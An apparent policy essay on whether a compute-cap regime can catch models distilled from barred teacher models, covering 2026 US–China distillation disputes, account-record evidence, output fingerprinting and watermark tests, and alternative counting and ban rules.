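The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22.

The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, which would do little about Airbnb's copy of Qwen. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he wrote (quoted in Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*).

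According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access to a listed company's models unless the user had a licence. But Zhipu is on the list and American cloud services offer its models, which suggests otherwise. Freezing a company's property would go further. Just Security warns that this could affect payments, hosting and licences, and raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open weights.

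Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations and also called distillation widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. It told reviewers it hadn't copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages containing AI-generated text.

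American developers also train on Chinese models' outputs. Asia Times reports that Thinking Machines Lab began post-training its Inkling model on text generated by Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, publishes the model's weights, whereas Anthropic forbids commercial use of Claude in China. American officials object mainly to distillation without permission, but whether a developer had permission would be irrelevant to a compute cap.

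### What the account records show

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It matched some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI similarly pointed to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

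If the records are accurate, they are good evidence of who collected the answers and what kind of answers they wanted, but they can't establish which model the accused companies trained on those answers or how much the model improved. Anthropic's post summarises the records without reproducing them and describes no test of the Chinese models. Just Security supports strong measures against the companies but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular developer's work.

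The parties to a compute cap would have even less evidence about D. Anthropic had a strong reason to expose companies that were copying its product. H's developer would have the equivalent records, but it might not want to share them if D's developer is a good customer. If H's weights are public, D's developer can run H on its own machines, and H's developer will have no record of the questions.

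### Testing the student

The parties could try to recognise H's influence in D itself. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave models 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 most likely continuations. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of continuations the two lists shared by the number of distinct continuations across both lists. Two lists with 10 entries in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

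They then looked for the base models of five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, among 33 candidates. The true base ranked first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative, such as another version of the same Qwen model. The test therefore narrows the search to the base model's family but doesn't reliably identify the base model itself. In these cases the family came from Alibaba or Meta, not from DeepSeek.

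Wu and colleagues also tested whether the students' answers resembled their teacher's. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, the same questions and compared the first words of its answers with those of 13 other models. Two R1 students agreed with it 85 percent of the time, but Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which is not an R1 student, agreed 86 percent of the time. As a group, the students didn't clearly stand out from the other models. Randomly assigning the "student" label would produce a difference that large about one time in eight (p = 0.13).

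In a more promising comparison, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 69 percent of the time, and the R1 student built on Llama agreed 79 percent of the time. This is only one pair, but it suggests a better test for D. If D's developer had to keep a checkpoint from before the distillation, an inspector could measure whether later training increased D's agreement with H. The inspector would still have to rule out other causes of an increase.

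In 2025, Somin Wadhwa and colleagues tried to identify teacher models from their student models' writing. Shared phrases were an unreliable clue, but the students' preferred grammatical patterns resembled their teachers'. Like Qiu and colleagues' test of descent, the method can only choose from the candidates it is given. It would also have no trace of H's writing to detect if H had only graded D's attempts.

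### Marked outputs and text from the web

The developer of a teacher model can watermark its outputs to make them easier to trace. In a common design, software uses a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as "green" before each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. Ordinary text contains about 50 percent green words. A student model trained on enough watermarked text picks up the same bias.

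Suppose an inspector finds 5,200 green words in 10,000 that D writes. That is four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected by chance, since the standard deviation is 50. An unmarked model would score that high about three times in 100,000. Tom Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that such traces can remain detectable even if only 5 percent of the student's training text carries the watermark. But Leyi Pan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student's developer can remove the inherited mark. H's developer would also have to add the watermark and give the parties the key, and it has no interest in doing either.

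Even a clear trace of H in D wouldn't prove that D's developer had queried H. People post AI-generated answers on websites, and developers collect those pages for training. DeepSeek gave this explanation for the AI-generated text in its base model's training data. D might also have been distilled from another model that was itself distilled from H, and whose developer published it without naming H as the source.

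Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same human writing. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on identical text but sharing no weights had an average similarity of 0.48. Fine-tuned models and their bases averaged 0.39, and pairs with no known connection averaged 0.22. A high score between D and H might therefore mean only that both developers used the same collection of web pages.

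### Which computation to count for D

D's own training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the cap. If the parties ignored the teacher, D would be legal, and the authority would need only D's training records to confirm it. But H's developer could then sell H's answers to companies worldwide, and each could use them to train a student under the cap. Much of H's capability would then enter the parties' markets even though H itself was barred.

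The AI Act's method would change little. It counts the computation used to generate D's training text, but not the computation used to train H. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines seem to follow the same approach, except for generated text that is already public. With 400 billion weights, H could generate about 6 trillion tokens for D before D reached the cap, far more than a distillation is likely to need. If H's developer published the answers as a free dataset, even the computation used to generate them might not count.

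The rule in *Keep the Future Human* would add all of H's training compute to D's total, bringing it to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. This stops the evasion but is hard to apply fairly. If a web page used to train a model contained one of H's answers, that model's total would rise by 10^26 FLOP. As H's text spread across the web, almost every new model would exceed the cap.

Counting H's training compute in proportion to its share of D's training text would avoid this, but D would stay under the cap. Suppose D has 100 billion weights and its developer trained it on 8.3 trillion tokens, including 100 billion generated by H. H's share is 1.2 percent, which adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings D's total to 6.2 × 10^24. H could generate up to 5 percent of the text before D exceeded the cap. The proportion of text is a poor measure of H's contribution because a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a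 valuable skill.

Any such count is harder when the teacher model was itself trained on another model's answers. Kimi K2.5 seems to be under the cap by itself, but if Moonshot also trained it on Claude's answers, the full rule would add the computation used to train Claude to Kimi's total and then to Inkling's. Thinking Machines Lab couldn't calculate Inkling's total, because it would have to know how Moonshot had trained Kimi and how much computation Anthropic had used.

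### Banning H as a teacher

The parties could instead forbid developers to train a model on the outputs of any model the parties have refused. The test would then be whether D's developer knowingly used H's outputs, regardless of how much text it took. To cover other forms of teaching, the ban would also have to include using H to grade answers or write practice tasks.

| Rule | D's total in FLOP | D | A model that met H's text only by accident | What the authority has to know |
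|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the teacher | 5 × 10^24 | Legal | Legal | D's own training computation |
| Count only the writing of 100 billion tokens | 5.08 × 10^24 | Legal | Legal | D's own computation and how much text H wrote |
| Add all of H's training | 1.05 × 10^26 | Barred | Barred | Every teacher and its training total |
| Ban training on H's outputs | 5 × 10^24 | Barred | Legal | Whether the developer knowingly used H |

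The House bill has some useful wording that would let officials infer the purpose of someone's questions from their number and pattern, their focus on particular abilities, and their timing relative to another model's development. But it exempts training that the teacher model's owner has authorised. H's developer would gladly authorise D, so a ban that supports a compute cap can't depend on the owner's permission.

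The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, criticises the bill for relying heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary and change often. The think tank wants the bill to focus on intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would be a sensible limit for a law against theft, but D's developer may have committed no fraud. The think tank also wants stronger evidence before the government publicly names an attacker. The parties should be equally cautious before refusing a model, since a false accusation could ruin a small developer.

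D's developer is in a party country, so the authority can require it to log where its training text came from and to keep checkpoints. An inspector could repeat parts of the training, as in the method of Choi and colleagues, to catch a developer that had replaced H's answers with other text in its records. Repeating the training wouldn't reveal who wrote the text, so a developer could keep H's answers in its records and attribute them to its own staff. To detect the false attribution, the authority might need payment records, cloud logs or an employee willing to talk.

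The parties should bar D if the evidence shows that its developer knowingly trained it with H, but admit a model whose developer only collected public web pages with reasonable care. If they bar D, they should also list it as a forbidden teacher, or its developer could use it to train a replacement. Student models from non-party countries would be much harder to catch. Their developers can refuse to show their records, and the tests available so far can't prove which models they used as teachers. Many of these students would therefore probably enter the market as ordinary models under the cap.
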